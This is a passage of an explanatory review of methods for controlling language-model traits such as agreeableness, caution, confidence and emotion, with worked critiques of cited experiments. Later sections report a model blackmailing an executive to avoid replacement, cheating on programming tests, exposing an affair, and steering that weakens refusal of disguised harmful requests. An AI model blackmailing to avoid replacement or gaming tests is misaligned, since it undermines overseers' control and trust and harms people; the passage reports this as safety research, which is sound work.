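On a scale from 0 to 100, a request for 60 becomes 0.4 e_low + 0.6 e_high. Requests for 59 and 60 therefore give the model almost identical inputs. But equal steps in the input may not produce equal changes in the text, because the model has to learn from examples what each point between e_low and e_high means.

Samuel and colleagues tested the method on response length. They trained models on responses of 1 to 200 words, labelled with their actual word counts and spread roughly evenly over the range. They then gave each model 1,000 instructions at ten requested lengths, from 20 to 200 words. The mean response length matched the requested length almost exactly at all ten lengths, so the control was linear and calibrated.

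Individual responses were also fairly close to the requested length. In Llama 3 8B, 72% were within 10% of it, compared with 39% when the prompt asked for an exact number of words. In Gemma 7B, the share rose from 10% to 68%. The method's share of responses within 10 words of the target was also 7 to 16 percentage points higher than that of Ruler, which uses a separate token for each length.

Length is unusually easy to control. Word counts have no rating errors, and the training data covered the whole range, so noisy and rare labels are barely a problem. Agreeableness can't be measured by a simple count. Samuel and colleagues expect attributes such as politeness and sarcasm to be harder to control than length, because someone first has to decide what makes one response more polite than another.

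### A signal at every layer

*PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) supplies the Big Five scores at nearly every layer of the model instead of only at the input. In a transformer's *attention* step, each token gathers information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a key, a vector used to calculate how much weight it gets, and a value, a vector containing the information it contributes. PsychAdapter adds a dummy token at the start of the text. In every layer except the last, learned matrices convert the five scores into the dummy token's key and value, so all later tokens can draw on the scores. Vu and colleagues train these matrices together with a low-rank adapter.

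The scores are in standard deviations from the mean, so 0 is average and +3 is extremely high. The training text was 500,000 tweets and the openings of about 680,000 blog posts, none of which had personality ratings. Vu and colleagues estimated the labels with a model that had learned to predict people's questionnaire scores from the topics they wrote about. That model was built for a person's whole collection of posts, but they applied it to single messages of a few dozen words at most, so the labels must contain a lot of error.

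Because the labels come from topics, changing the requested trait level partly changes what the model writes about. Given the opening "I like to", the model writes about partying with friends at high extraversion and about reading or computer games at low extraversion. This is useful for generating typical posts. In a chatbot, however, the user usually chooses the topic, and the developer wants the same advice, for example about a kitchen, to sound more or less agreeable.

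Vu and colleagues asked two personality psychologists to match groups of generated messages to settings of −3, 0 and +3. The psychologists were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With five settings from −3 to +3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 68% to 77% of the time, depending on the opening words and which model generated the messages, compared with 20% for guessing. When Gemma 2B generated the messages, Claude was right 77% of the time with PsychAdapter but only 53% with ordinary prompting.

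The five settings therefore produce distinguishable text, but this kind of matching is weak evidence of how far apart the trait levels are. A judge who notices small differences could match settings that produced trait scores of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 as well as settings that produced 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The extreme settings may also depend on very few examples, since only about one post in 740 scores above +3 if the estimated scores follow a normal distribution.

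### How FATE-5 works

FATE-5 turns the five requested scores into a *soft prompt*, a sequence of vectors that the model processes like token embeddings but that don't correspond to words. A small two-layer network, the *encoder*, converts a profile such as (50, 50, 50, 60, 50) into 64 of these vectors, which go before the conversation. Cho and colleagues train only the encoder in this stage, not the language model.

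The encoder learns from two losses. The *dialogue loss* is the usual language-modelling loss on about 46,000 replies labelled with personality profiles. The *survey loss* trains the model to fill in questionnaires as somebody with the requested profile would. For each questionnaire item with answers from 1 to 5, Cho and colleagues calculate the right answer directly from the requested score b:

answer = round(1 + 4b/100).

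If agreeing with the item indicates a low level of the trait, the formula is round(5 − 4b/100). For an agreeableness of 90, the formulas give 4.6 and 1.4 before rounding, so the model should answer 5 to "is kind to almost everyone" and 1 to "starts quarrels with others". The survey loss is computed only on the answer digit. Training starts with a warm-up on dialogue alone, then weights the two losses 0.6 and 0.4.

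Cho and colleagues found that the soft prompt made conversations less natural, so they added a second stage. The model writes five candidate replies for each of 200 random profiles, and Llama 3.1 70B gives every reply a naturalness score and an estimated Big Five profile. The reward is

naturalness − λ × (RMSE between the estimated and requested profiles).

With λ = 1, a reply with a naturalness of 75 and a profile error of 30 gets a reward of 45, and one with a naturalness of 50 and an error of 10 gets 40, so the more natural reply ranks higher. With λ = 2, the rewards are 15 and 30, so the more accurate reply ranks higher. *Direct preference optimization* then trains a low-rank adapter to make the best candidate for each profile more likely relative to the worst.

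### The questionnaire results

Cho and colleagues trained on two questionnaires and tested on two others, with the questions rephrased as natural conversation. They compared FATE-5 with Big5-Scaler prompts, steering vectors, their own version of PsychAdapter, and DPG, in which a network converts the profile into a low-rank adapter. Each cell below gives the correlation from a sweep of one trait, followed by the RMSE over 25 random profiles:

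| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric prompt | 0.93 / 20.7 | 0.86 / 18.0 | 0.65 / 25.4 |
| Steering vectors | 0.45 / 28.8 | 0.74 / 28.6 | 0.78 / 26.8 |
| PsychAdapter version | 0.67 / 28.8 | 0.36 / 39.8 | 0.66 / 27.3 |
| DPG | 0.74 / 28.5 | 0.48 / 30.8 | 0.69 / 28.7 |
| FATE-5 | 0.99 / 10.5 | 0.99 / 8.9 | 0.98 / 12.4 |

FATE-5 has by far the lowest error in all three models. When the questions required a single-digit answer instead, its correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99, while those of the other methods ranged from −0.10 to 0.94.

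All the other methods except the numeric prompt have errors close to 28.9 or larger, even though their correlations are positive. For steering, this is probably due in part to how Cho and colleagues convert requests into coefficients. A request for 50 becomes a coefficient of 0, which leaves the model unchanged, and chat models often rate themselves well above the midpoint for agreeableness. Steering then starts from the wrong level, even if it moves the trait in the right direction.

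The comparison favours FATE-5 because it is the only method in the table that trained on questionnaires. The other trained methods used the same dialogue data without the survey loss, so FATE-5's low error could come from the survey training rather than the soft prompt. Giving DPG the same training might close much of the gap. The results are also weak evidence about PsychAdapter as published, because Cho and colleagues' version adds vectors to the middle layers of an unchanged model, while the original supplies keys and values in nearly every layer and also trains an adapter.

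The test questionnaires were new to FATE-5, but not very different from the training ones. One test questionnaire, the BFI-2, is a revised and extended version of the Big Five Inventory, which FATE-5 trained on. The items and phrasing were new, so the model learned more than a list of answers. But it may still have learned mostly how to describe itself, and a model's self-description can be a poor guide to how it treats users.

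Even for self-description, a correlation of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that equal increases in the requested level produce equal increases in the measured level. The survey loss rounds every answer to one of five options. A request for 60 gives 1 + 2.4 = 3.4, which rounds to 3, the same answer as for a request for 50. Every request between 37.5 and 62.5 has the same correct answers. A model that learned these answers perfectly would have a response curve with five flat steps, at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

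A staircase like this gives a developer 50 when they request 60, but it still scores very well on the usual measures. In a sweep from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, its correlation with the request is 0.98. For requests spread evenly over the scale, its RMSE is 25/√12, or about 7.2, which is lower than any error in the table. FATE-5 might be smoother, because the encoder receives the exact score and different items could switch answers at different points. But the reported numbers fit a staircase about as well as a straight line.

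### The conversation results

For the dialogue test, two copies of a model with random profiles talked for ten turns about a topic chosen to bring out one trait, such as a disagreement with a friend for agreeableness. Three judge models then picked the speaker with more of the trait and rated how natural the conversation was. Each method had 100 dialogues per model. The cells give the percentage of correct picks, where guessing gives 50%, followed by naturalness out of 100:

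| Model | Numeric prompt | Steering vectors | PsychAdapter version | DPG | FATE-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.7 / 39.4 | 77.3 / 2.6 | 77.0 / 14.7 | 66.7 / 33.8 | 75.3 / 43.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.3 / 54.1 | 74.3 / 7.9 | 78.7 / 28.2 | 63.0 / 34.8 | 76.3 / 39.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 51.3 / 39.8 | 80.3 / 21.6 | 69.7 / 21.0 | 69.7 / 26.9 | 72.7 / 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, human raters | 73.3 / 74.4 | 78.5 / 20.2 | 71.2 / 53.6 | 69.9 / 66.2 | 78.7 / 67.8 |

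Steering made the difference between speakers as easy to spot as FATE-5 did, but it made the conversations much less natural. Their naturalness score of 2.6 is about 1.1 on the judges' original scale from 1 to 5. Human raters scored the steered Llama conversations higher than the judges did but still found them much less natural than the others. Cho and colleagues tested a small set of steering strengths, ruled out those that produced degenerate text, and chose the one that best predicted held-out training replies. Weaker steering might have sounded more natural.

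The human raters judged only ten dialogues per method, although about twenty people rated each dialogue. That is enough to show that steering sounded unnatural, but not enough to show that FATE-5's 78.7% is really better than the numeric prompt's 73.3%.

FATE-5's accuracy of roughly three in four doesn't show that its control is linear, or even that it has more than two levels, because a two-level control could score about the same. Suppose a control makes the speaker disagreeable for requests below 50 and agreeable for all others, and the judge always notices the difference. Two random requests fall on opposite sides of 50 half the time, and the judge is then right. The other half of the time, the speakers are equally agreeable and the judge has to guess, so overall accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Real judges make mistakes, which would lower a two-level control's score, so FATE-5 may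 well have more than two levels.

The numeric prompt might also have done better with different wording. In a further test on Llama 3 8B, Cho and colleagues replaced the Big5-Scaler wording with a prompt that puts a short description next to each number, and removed or changed parts of FATE-5:

| Version | Correct picks | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Full FATE-5 | 75.3% | 43.0 |
| No preference stage | 71.3% | 37.5 |
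| Numeric prompt with descriptions | 69.0% | 46.2 |
| The same prompt plus preference stage | 60.0% | 48.8 |
| No survey loss | 51.3% | 34.2 |
| Preference stage with λ = 0 | 62.7% | 19.4 |
| Preference stage with λ = 2 | 78.7% | 32.5 |
| Training only on the best replies | 69.7% | 41.3 |

The new prompt scored 6.3 percentage points below FATE-5 and sounded slightly more natural. With 100 independent dialogues per version, the standard error of that difference is also about 6.3 points, so FATE-5's advantage over a well-written prompt could be due to chance.

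The descriptions in that prompt may also have made the control more like a switch. In the published example, an agreeableness of 45 and an extraversion of 60 are both labeled "moderate", but the first is described as "skeptical, competitive, and less inclined to compromise" and the second as "outgoing, energetic, and socially enthusiastic". A model that follows the words more than the numbers would turn a small difference in the request into a large difference in personality.

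Setting λ to 0 made the conversations less natural, even though naturalness was then the whole reward. The judge rated naturalness on only five levels, so the candidates for most profiles tied, and only 37 of the 200 profiles produced a usable pair, compared with 198 at λ = 1. The model trained on those 37 pairs wrote replies about a third as long.

### What the survey training adds

Without the survey loss, the judges picked the right speaker 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance. This is the best evidence that FATE-5's questionnaire training does more than change questionnaire answers. Training the model to describe itself as agreeable also made its conversation more recognisably agreeable, even though none of the questionnaire items were conversations.

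This is likely because the dialogue loss, like the loss for any labelled reply, does little to train the encoder to use the profile. The survey loss, by contrast, depends only on the answer digit, which the model would have to guess without the profile.

The dialogue data can teach traits even without the survey loss, since judges identified the right speaker 70% to 79% of the time when PsychAdapter was trained on the same replies alone. The drop to chance may therefore be specific to the soft prompt or its training settings. Cho and colleagues tested the soft prompt without the survey loss only in dialogue and with Llama 3 8B, so we also don't know how much the survey loss reduces the questionnaire error.

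It is even less clear how the model could learn a level of 60. About 30,000 of the training replies come from Big5-Chat, where each speaker was told to be high or low in one trait. The other four traits are labeled neutral, although nobody measured them. If the five traits appear equally often, about 6,000 of these replies have a high or low label for agreeableness and about 24,000 have a neutral one. In these replies, the neutral label means "no instruction about agreeableness", so the model learns to associate it with however agreeable those speakers happened to be. If they were as agreeable as a typical chatbot, a request for 50 could produce 80.

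Training on high, low and neutral examples also doesn't determine how the model behaves at the levels between them. Any rising curve through the three points fits the labels equally well, so a request for 75 could produce text close to neutral or close to the maximum. The model could also match an intermediate request on average by writing very agreeable replies more often, instead of making each reply moderately agreeable.

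The other 16,000 or so replies are Reddit comments from the PANDORA collection, and they do have intermediate labels. But each label is the Big Five score of the comment's author, and an author who scores 60 for agreeableness can write a furious comment and a kind one on the same day. Because each author's comments vary so much, the differences between comments labeled 50, 60 and 70 are faint. The survey loss gives the encoder a much clearer signal about intermediate levels, but because of the rounding, it treats 50 and 60 as the same.

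## Whether behaviour follows the trait score: agreeableness, caution and emotion

A developer who sets a model's agreeableness to 60 usually cares less about the 60 than about what the model then does, such as whether it gives in to a user who is wrong or helps with a fraud. That depends on two links. One runs from the control setting u to the trait score s(u). The other runs from the trait score to an act with consequences, such as refusing a request, placing a bet or sending an email. If b(u) is the rate of the act at setting u, the developer hopes that

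b(u) = g(s(u))

for some function g that rises or falls steadily, so that a known score implies a known rate.

The function g may slope the wrong way. There may also be no such function, because the setting may affect behaviour in ways the trait score doesn't measure. Two controls could then produce the same score but very different behaviour.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measured how steering with an altruism vector changed both a model's text and its choices when it divided money with another player. As the coefficient rose from 0 to 3, a judge rated the text as more altruistic, and the model gave more away. Negative coefficients down to −2 made its choices slightly more selfish, but below −2 its offers rose again. Coherence fell as steering got stronger in either direction, so the higher offers below −2 may have come from lost coherence rather than altruism.

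### Scaling and inverting Big Five adapters

*Persona Cartography* (2026) controls the Big Five traits by scaling low-rank adapters. The researchers trained an amplifier and a suppressor for each trait, starting from a short "constitution". The constitution for high agreeableness is a first-person description of a model that is highly agreeable and doesn't vary on the other four traits.

A teacher model writes a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt, and direct preference optimization trains the adapter on these pairs. The adapter then trains on text in which the model reflects on its own character and talks to itself. The model therefore learns both to act agreeably and to describe itself as agreeable.

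In six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the target trait's score moved mostly in one direction as the adapter's scale increased. Each of the ten adapters for Llama 3.1 8B changed its target trait more than the other traits, and summing adapters roughly added their effects. In 15-turn conversations, an adapter kept openness low throughout, while a system prompt lowered it only temporarily. Large adapter scales made the models worse at general tests, though less so in larger models.

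Applying an adapter with a negative scale reverses its effect. In a test on Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express growing frustration when it can't solve a problem, the neuroticism amplifier increased the frustration and the suppressor reduced it. Multiplying the amplifier by −1 had about the same effect as the suppressor.

Agreeableness had a less obvious effect on behaviour. Lowering it made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests more often. Raising it made the model harder to trick into harmful replies, but the model also refused more harmless requests. No single adapter reduced harmful compliance while keeping refusals of harmless requests low. Combining the amplifiers for agreeableness and conscientiousness came closest, reducing harmful compliance with few extra refusals.

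### What the training text means by agreeableness

The constitution's definition of agreeableness includes altruism and concern for others as well as trust and compliance. Compliance favours doing what the user asks, while altruism favours refusing to help hurt someone. If agreeableness meant only saying yes, we would expect the opposite result.

Suppose the agreeableness score is the average of a compliance score and an altruism score. Suppose also that each point of compliance raises the rate at which the model helps with harmful requests by 0.2 percentage points, and each point of altruism lowers it by 0.5. Training that raises both scores by 20 points raises agreeableness by 20 points and lowers the rate by 6 percentage points. Training that raises compliance by 40 points and leaves altruism unchanged also raises agreeableness by 20 points, but it raises the rate by 8 percentage points.

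This would explain the results in *Persona Cartography*. It would also explain the refusals of harmless requests, if a model with more concern for others also classifies some harmless requests as harmful. The obvious test would be to train separate adapters for compliance and altruism, which the researchers didn't do.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Training on low-agreeableness conversations left four models at least as safe as before, while training on a standard set of empathetic conversations made three of them easier to trick into harmful replies. The low-agreeableness training also kept replies about as warm or made them warmer, so "low agreeableness" there can't have meant callousness. The two studies probably disagree about the direction of the effect because they trained different mixtures of traits under the same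 name.

In *Persona Cartography*, the control adapter had almost as large an effect as the agreeableness amplifier on how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly objected to its answer. The control adapter should have changed very little, because under its constitution the model was not supposed to vary on any of the five traits.

Let P be the effect of the training procedure itself on the apology rate, and T the effect of the trait. If effects are proportional to scale, the amplifier changes the rate by P + T, the suppressor by P − T, and the inverted amplifier by −P − T. Half the difference between the amplifier and the suppressor isolates T, but comparing the amplifier with the original model, or inverting it, leaves P and T combined. Suppose the control adapter adds 18 percentage points and the amplifier adds 20. Only 2 of the 20 points then come from agreeableness. Inverting the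 amplifier would lower the apology rate by 20 points, which would look like excellent control of sycophancy through agreeableness, but 18 of those points would come from reversing a side effect of training.

### The same persona, prompted and steered

A model's behaviour can depend on how the developer set a trait, not only on the trait score. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same personas through prompts and through steering vectors, then checked their replies to harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, a highly agreeable and conscientious persona was among the safest when prompted and the most dangerous when steered.

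To test whether steering was simply stronger, Li and colleagues matched the two methods so that the persona came across equally strongly in harmless conversations. Even then, the steered model gave unsafe replies to about 80% of harmful requests, compared with under 5% for the prompted model. The steered replies were coherent, so the result doesn't come from garbled text that confused the safety classifier.

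The paper's partial explanation is that, in this model, the direction for conscientiousness points partly away from the direction associated with refusal, so steering towards conscientiousness weakens refusal regardless of what the word means. In Gemma 3 27B and two Qwen3.5 models, by contrast, prompted personas were more dangerous on average than steered ones.

*Persona Cartography* raised the same two traits in the same Llama model with adapters, and the model became safer. The studies used different test requests, so their effect sizes aren't comparable, but the trait names alone clearly don't determine even the direction of the effect. An adapter trained on whole replies presumably learns when a conscientious character would refuse, whereas a steering vector adds the same shift whatever the request.

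### Four kinds of caution

Caution is an even looser term. If a user tells an AI agent to clear the old files off a shared drive, the agent could refuse, ask which files the user means, move the files to an archive so that a mistake is easy to undo, or delete them while warning that it isn't sure which ones are old. A judge could reasonably call any of these responses cautious.

Suppose a caution score averages four behaviours, including refusing and asking questions. One model scores 80 for refusing, another scores 80 for asking, and both score 40 for each of their other three behaviours, so both average 50. The user gets a refusal from the first and a sensible question from the second. A developer who turns caution up from 50 to 60 could get more refusals or more questions. Even uncertainty alone has several parts, and *U-Space* (2026) finds separate steering directions for four kinds,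 including ambiguity.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied steering against over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Their example is a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. They checked whether the steered model kept its general abilities and whether it still refused harmful requests, both when these were stated openly and when they were disguised to get past its safeguards.

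Across several steering methods and four models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering generally reduced over-refusal and mostly preserved general ability and refusal of plainly harmful requests. However, the models became worse at resisting disguised harmful requests, even when the researchers had designed the steering to protect refusal. Two steering settings with the same refusal rate on an ordinary safety test can therefore differ in safety.

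### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Hedging has some of the smoothest response curves of any trait. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were of answering a question correctly. They made a vector from high-confidence and low-confidence ratings and scaled it to the average length of the residual stream. These are some of the mean ratings:

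| Coefficient | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 18 | 29 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 71 | 86 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 23 | 51 | 57 | 65 | 65 | 89 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, common misconceptions | 53 | 54 | 56 | 60 | 61 | 63 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11 | 39 | 86 | 88 | 92 | 94 | 96 |

The first three rows come from a set of twelve curves for models without chat training. Those twelve curves contain only one tie and one drop, of 0.2 points. Miao and Ungar call the relationship approximately linear, which describes the first row better than the second. The last row shows the chat version of Llama steered with the original version's vector. Its score starts at 88, so it has little room to rise, but it falls 47 points between −0.25 and −0.5.

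Higher stated confidence doesn't mean the model is right more often. The direction that predicts accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the one that predicts stated confidence, with a cosine below 0.04. In the experiment above, the models rated their confidence without solving the problems. When they did both in one reply, steering confidence more strongly made their answers less accurate.

A judge who looks for cautious wording may not notice the change either. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also raised and lowered stated confidence by steering, and none of the answers in its dataset contained words such as "maybe" or "probably".

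Even when steering steadily lowers a model's stated confidence, the usefulness of that confidence can rise and then fall. If a model is right 60% of the time but states 90% confidence, lowering the stated confidence to 60% makes it match the model's accuracy, but lowering it to 30% makes it as misleading as it was at 90%. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found this pattern when it steered models against overconfidence. In most of the six combinations of model and dataset, the match between confidence and accuracy improved up to a moderate steering strength, then levelled off or got worse.

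A model can be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, so no single coefficient can correct its stated confidence on all of them. Miao and Ungar estimated the chance of a correct answer from the model's activations and chose a coefficient for each question. On maths problems, this reduced the average gap between Llama's stated confidence and its accuracy from 14.9 points to 3.7.

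### Taking risks and asking questions

Risk-averse behaviour is easy to measure, since a model either takes a gamble or doesn't. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma 2 9B choose 3,000 times between the gamble it had just chosen and a new one. They measured its risk preference from the gambles it tended to keep, then used regression to find a direction in its activations that predicted this measure.

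Steering along that direction changed the model's choices in other gambles, while a vector made from lists of words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* A direction built from a model's own betting changed how much it wagered, but internal features that researchers could read as signs of risk didn't.

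Zhu and colleagues also asked the model to rate how risky 150 real activities were, from bungee jumping to cheating in an exam. Steering with the vector from the gambles changed these ratings most at layer 8 but the choices most at layer 39. A developer who tuned the control on ratings would probably pick the wrong layer for choices.

Steering gives finer control over risk-taking than prompting does. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), agents normally switched to a lottery once its prize reached about 125 tokens, and prompting them to take risks lowered this point to 20. Small changes in the prompt's wording had large and unpredictable effects. Steering moved the switching point more smoothly, with roughly monotone curves that flattened at the extremes. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) also found more gradual changes with steering than with prompting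 when a model chose between a stock fund and US Treasuries. Emotions can also change risk-taking sharply. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), one method of inducing fear made Qwen3 8B stop gambling almost completely.

Asking before acting is harder to steer. *AmbiSteer* (2026) gave models ambiguous questions about images and counted how often they asked for clarification. Qwen3-VL almost never did so by default. It asked 3% of the time with steering alone, 44% with a prompt alone, and 92% with both.

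Steering may shift the log-odds by the same amount with or without a prompt, even though it appears to work only with one. With a prompt, the rise from 44% to 92% adds about 2.7 to the log-odds. Without one, the starting rate was 0.2%, and the same shift would raise it to only 3%, so the data fit a constant effect.

An agent that asks more often may still ask at the wrong times. *CLEAT* (2026) measured how often agents asked about vague instructions and how accurately they recognised whether an instruction needed a question. Agents with similar asking rates differed substantially in accuracy. An agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure but would annoy users with unnecessary questions.

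A developer can also avoid using a single number for caution. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model to choose between guessing, hedging and asking, based on numeric coefficients that set the trade-off between cost and accuracy. The model learns which response suits each trade-off.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how emotions affect the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed from these vectors the main patterns of variation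 in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text, to reduce content unrelated to emotion.

In one test, the model chose between pairs of tasks while the researchers applied steering vectors to the words describing some of the tasks. The steering strength was 0.5, meaning half the average length of the residual stream vectors. The "blissful" vector raised a task's Elo rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If two tasks started with equal ratings, the model would pick the steered task about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile".

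Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the work, describes a higher-stakes test in which the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. The model read that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early snapshot of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs, although the released version rarely does. Steering towards desperation raised the rate, and steering towards calm lowered it.

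A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but a large amount reduced it because the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which left it with no secret to use as a threat. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would think that strong anger made the model safer, even though the model had switched to another harmful act.

Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail. This is awkward for a developer who wants a calmer model, since calm and nervousness sound like opposites. Li and colleagues similarly found that neuroticism was the only Big Five trait whose direction in Llama pointed partly towards refusal. Lowering neuroticism may therefore both reduce frustration, as it did in Gemma, and remove some useful hesitation, though nobody has yet shown both effects in one model.

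Anthropic also gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. Again, steering towards desperation increased cheating and steering towards calm reduced it. When the researchers steered away from calm, the model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards desperation increased cheating by the same amount, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A judge scoring the text for desperation would have given those replies a low score, so the score would not have predicted the cheating.

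### A smaller replication

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a blog post, repeats the blackmail experiment on Gemma 3 12B with a single vector running from calm to desperate, and checks whether the text still makes sense:

| Coefficient | −2 (calm) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 (desperate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 0% | 13% | 67% | 80% | 0% |
| Coherent replies | 73% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 7% |

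The blackmail rate follows an inverted U, with zeros at −2 and 2. At −2, most replies were coherent and none contained blackmail, but at 2 nearly all replies were gibberish, so the two zeros aren't comparable. With 15 to 20 runs per setting, the drop from 67% to 13% is clear, but the rise from 67% to 80% could easily be chance.

Steering with four random vectors of the same strength as the −2 setting produced no coherent replies, so the calm direction had a more specific effect than just disturbing the model. There was no such comparison at −1, the setting with the best result. The post also tested a direction that could be used to predict, from the end of the model's reasoning, whether the model was about to commit blackmail. Steering along that direction barely changed the blackmail rate.

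### Gradual style and sudden acts

Style can change a little at a time. A reply can be slightly warmer, but an email to the executive's colleagues either goes out or doesn't. Suppose each unit of a control adds 1 to an internal pressure that varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and the model acts when the pressure passes 3. Suppose too that a judge's trait score rises by 10 points per unit of pressure:

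| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trait score | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Runs with the act | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

Both links are monotone here, and the first is linear. Yet raising the setting from 0 to 1 adds 2 percentage points to the rate of the act, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds 34. A developer who runs 50 tests at a setting of 1 would expect to see the act about once, and would have almost a one-in-three chance of never seeing it. Extrapolating from settings 0 and 1 would badly underestimate the rate at 3.

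The starting rate also affects how large an emotion's effect appears. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, found a blackmail rate of 86% without steering, 82% with calm added and 91% with calm subtracted. From a starting rate of 50%, the same shifts in log-odds would give 43% and 62%, a range of 19 percentage points instead of 9.

Strong steering can also push a model past a threshold it wouldn't otherwise reach. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered models with a vector for pain, and they began choosing harmful options over harmless ones. The 32-billion-parameter model still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so an ordinary ability test would have missed the change. A fear vector of the same length led to harmful choices in 3–16% of trials, compared with at most 1.5% without steering. Random vectors led to harmful choices in 8–19% of trials,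 so the fear vector's effect may not be specific to fear.

The pain direction was also active, without any steering, in 140 saved conversations where a user insulted, dismissed or gaslit the model. In 560 choices after those conversations, the model never pressed a button whose only effect was harm.

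## Setting several traits at once

A developer may want a model to score 60 on agreeableness and 50 on caution. If the agreeableness control also changes caution, the developer can't set the two controls one after the other and expect both scores to be right.

### The response matrix

Near the current settings, four slopes describe how two controls affect two traits. Here is an invented set, in trait points per unit of setting:

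| | Agreeableness control | Caution control |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness score | 20 | 8 |
| Caution score | −5 | 15 |

These slopes form the *response matrix*, J = [[20, 8], [−5, 15]]. For small changes,

Δs = JΔu,

where Δu lists the changes in the settings and Δs the resulting changes in the mean trait scores. The controls are *independent* if all the entries off the diagonal are zero, so that each control changes only its own trait.

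These two controls aren't independent. Raising the agreeableness control by 1 adds 20 points of agreeableness but removes 5 points of caution. To add the 20 points and keep caution where it is, the developer has to solve

20u₁ + 8u₂ = 20 and −5u₁ + 15u₂ = 0.

The solution is u₁ = 0.88 and u₂ = 0.29, rather than 1 and 0. The agreeableness control is set slightly below 1 because the caution control also adds 2.4 points of agreeableness.

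A developer who knows the side effects can therefore manage them, unless two controls do nearly the same thing. Suppose that, at a setting of 1, a warmth control adds 20 points of warmth and 18 of sycophancy, and a sycophancy control adds 18 points of warmth and 20 of sycophancy. Raising warmth by 20 points without changing sycophancy then requires setting the warmth control to 5.3 and the sycophancy control to −4.7, which is probably far outside the range where the text stays coherent. Warmth and sycophancy may be this hard to separate in practice. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that activations from its warmth and sycophancy examples didn't separate cleanly, and suggests that some examples meant to show only one trait showed both.

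### When the correction stops working

The settings of 0.88 and 0.29 are right only while J stays constant. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, steered Qwen 2.5 7B with a vector for nervousness and scored two traits:

| Coefficient | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 | 18.2 |

The three steps add 6.4, 32.6 and 51.2 points of nervousness, so the slope grows eightfold from the first step to the third. The ratio of the side effect to the main effect also changes. Each added point of nervousness comes with 0.14 points of carelessness in the first step, 0.24 in the second and 0.15 in the third.

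A single J also can't describe a trait near its ceiling. In the same model, a compassion vector with a coefficient of 1 raised the compassion score only from 90.8 to 95.9, while a coefficient of −1 lowered it to 71.8.

The effect of one control can also depend on the setting of the other. Suppose the agreeableness score in the invented example has an extra term of −6u₁u₂. At settings of 0.88 and 0.29, this term lowers the score by 1.6 points, which the developer may not notice. If the developer doubles both settings to get 40 points, the term lowers the score by 6.2 points, because it is proportional to the product of the settings. A developer can limit such errors by moving in small steps and measuring J again after each one.

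### Perpendicular, separate and uncorrelated

People who call two traits "independent" may mean that their steering vectors are perpendicular, that their controls have separate effects on the trait scores, or that the traits are uncorrelated in people. None of these guarantees the others.

To see why perpendicular vectors can have overlapping effects, let gᵢ be the direction in activation space in which the score of trait i rises fastest, with a length equal to the slope in that direction. For a small push along a steering vector vⱼ, the slope is the dot product

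Jᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ.

In two dimensions, take the perpendicular vectors v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). If g₁ = (20, 8) and g₂ = (−5, 15), the four dot products are the entries of the invented matrix. To stop v₁ from changing caution, the developer would have to make it perpendicular to g₂. Making it perpendicular to v₂ instead would change nothing here, because the two vectors are already perpendicular. The direction g₂ also depends on the later layers and on how the judge scores caution, and the angle between two steering vectors reflects neither.

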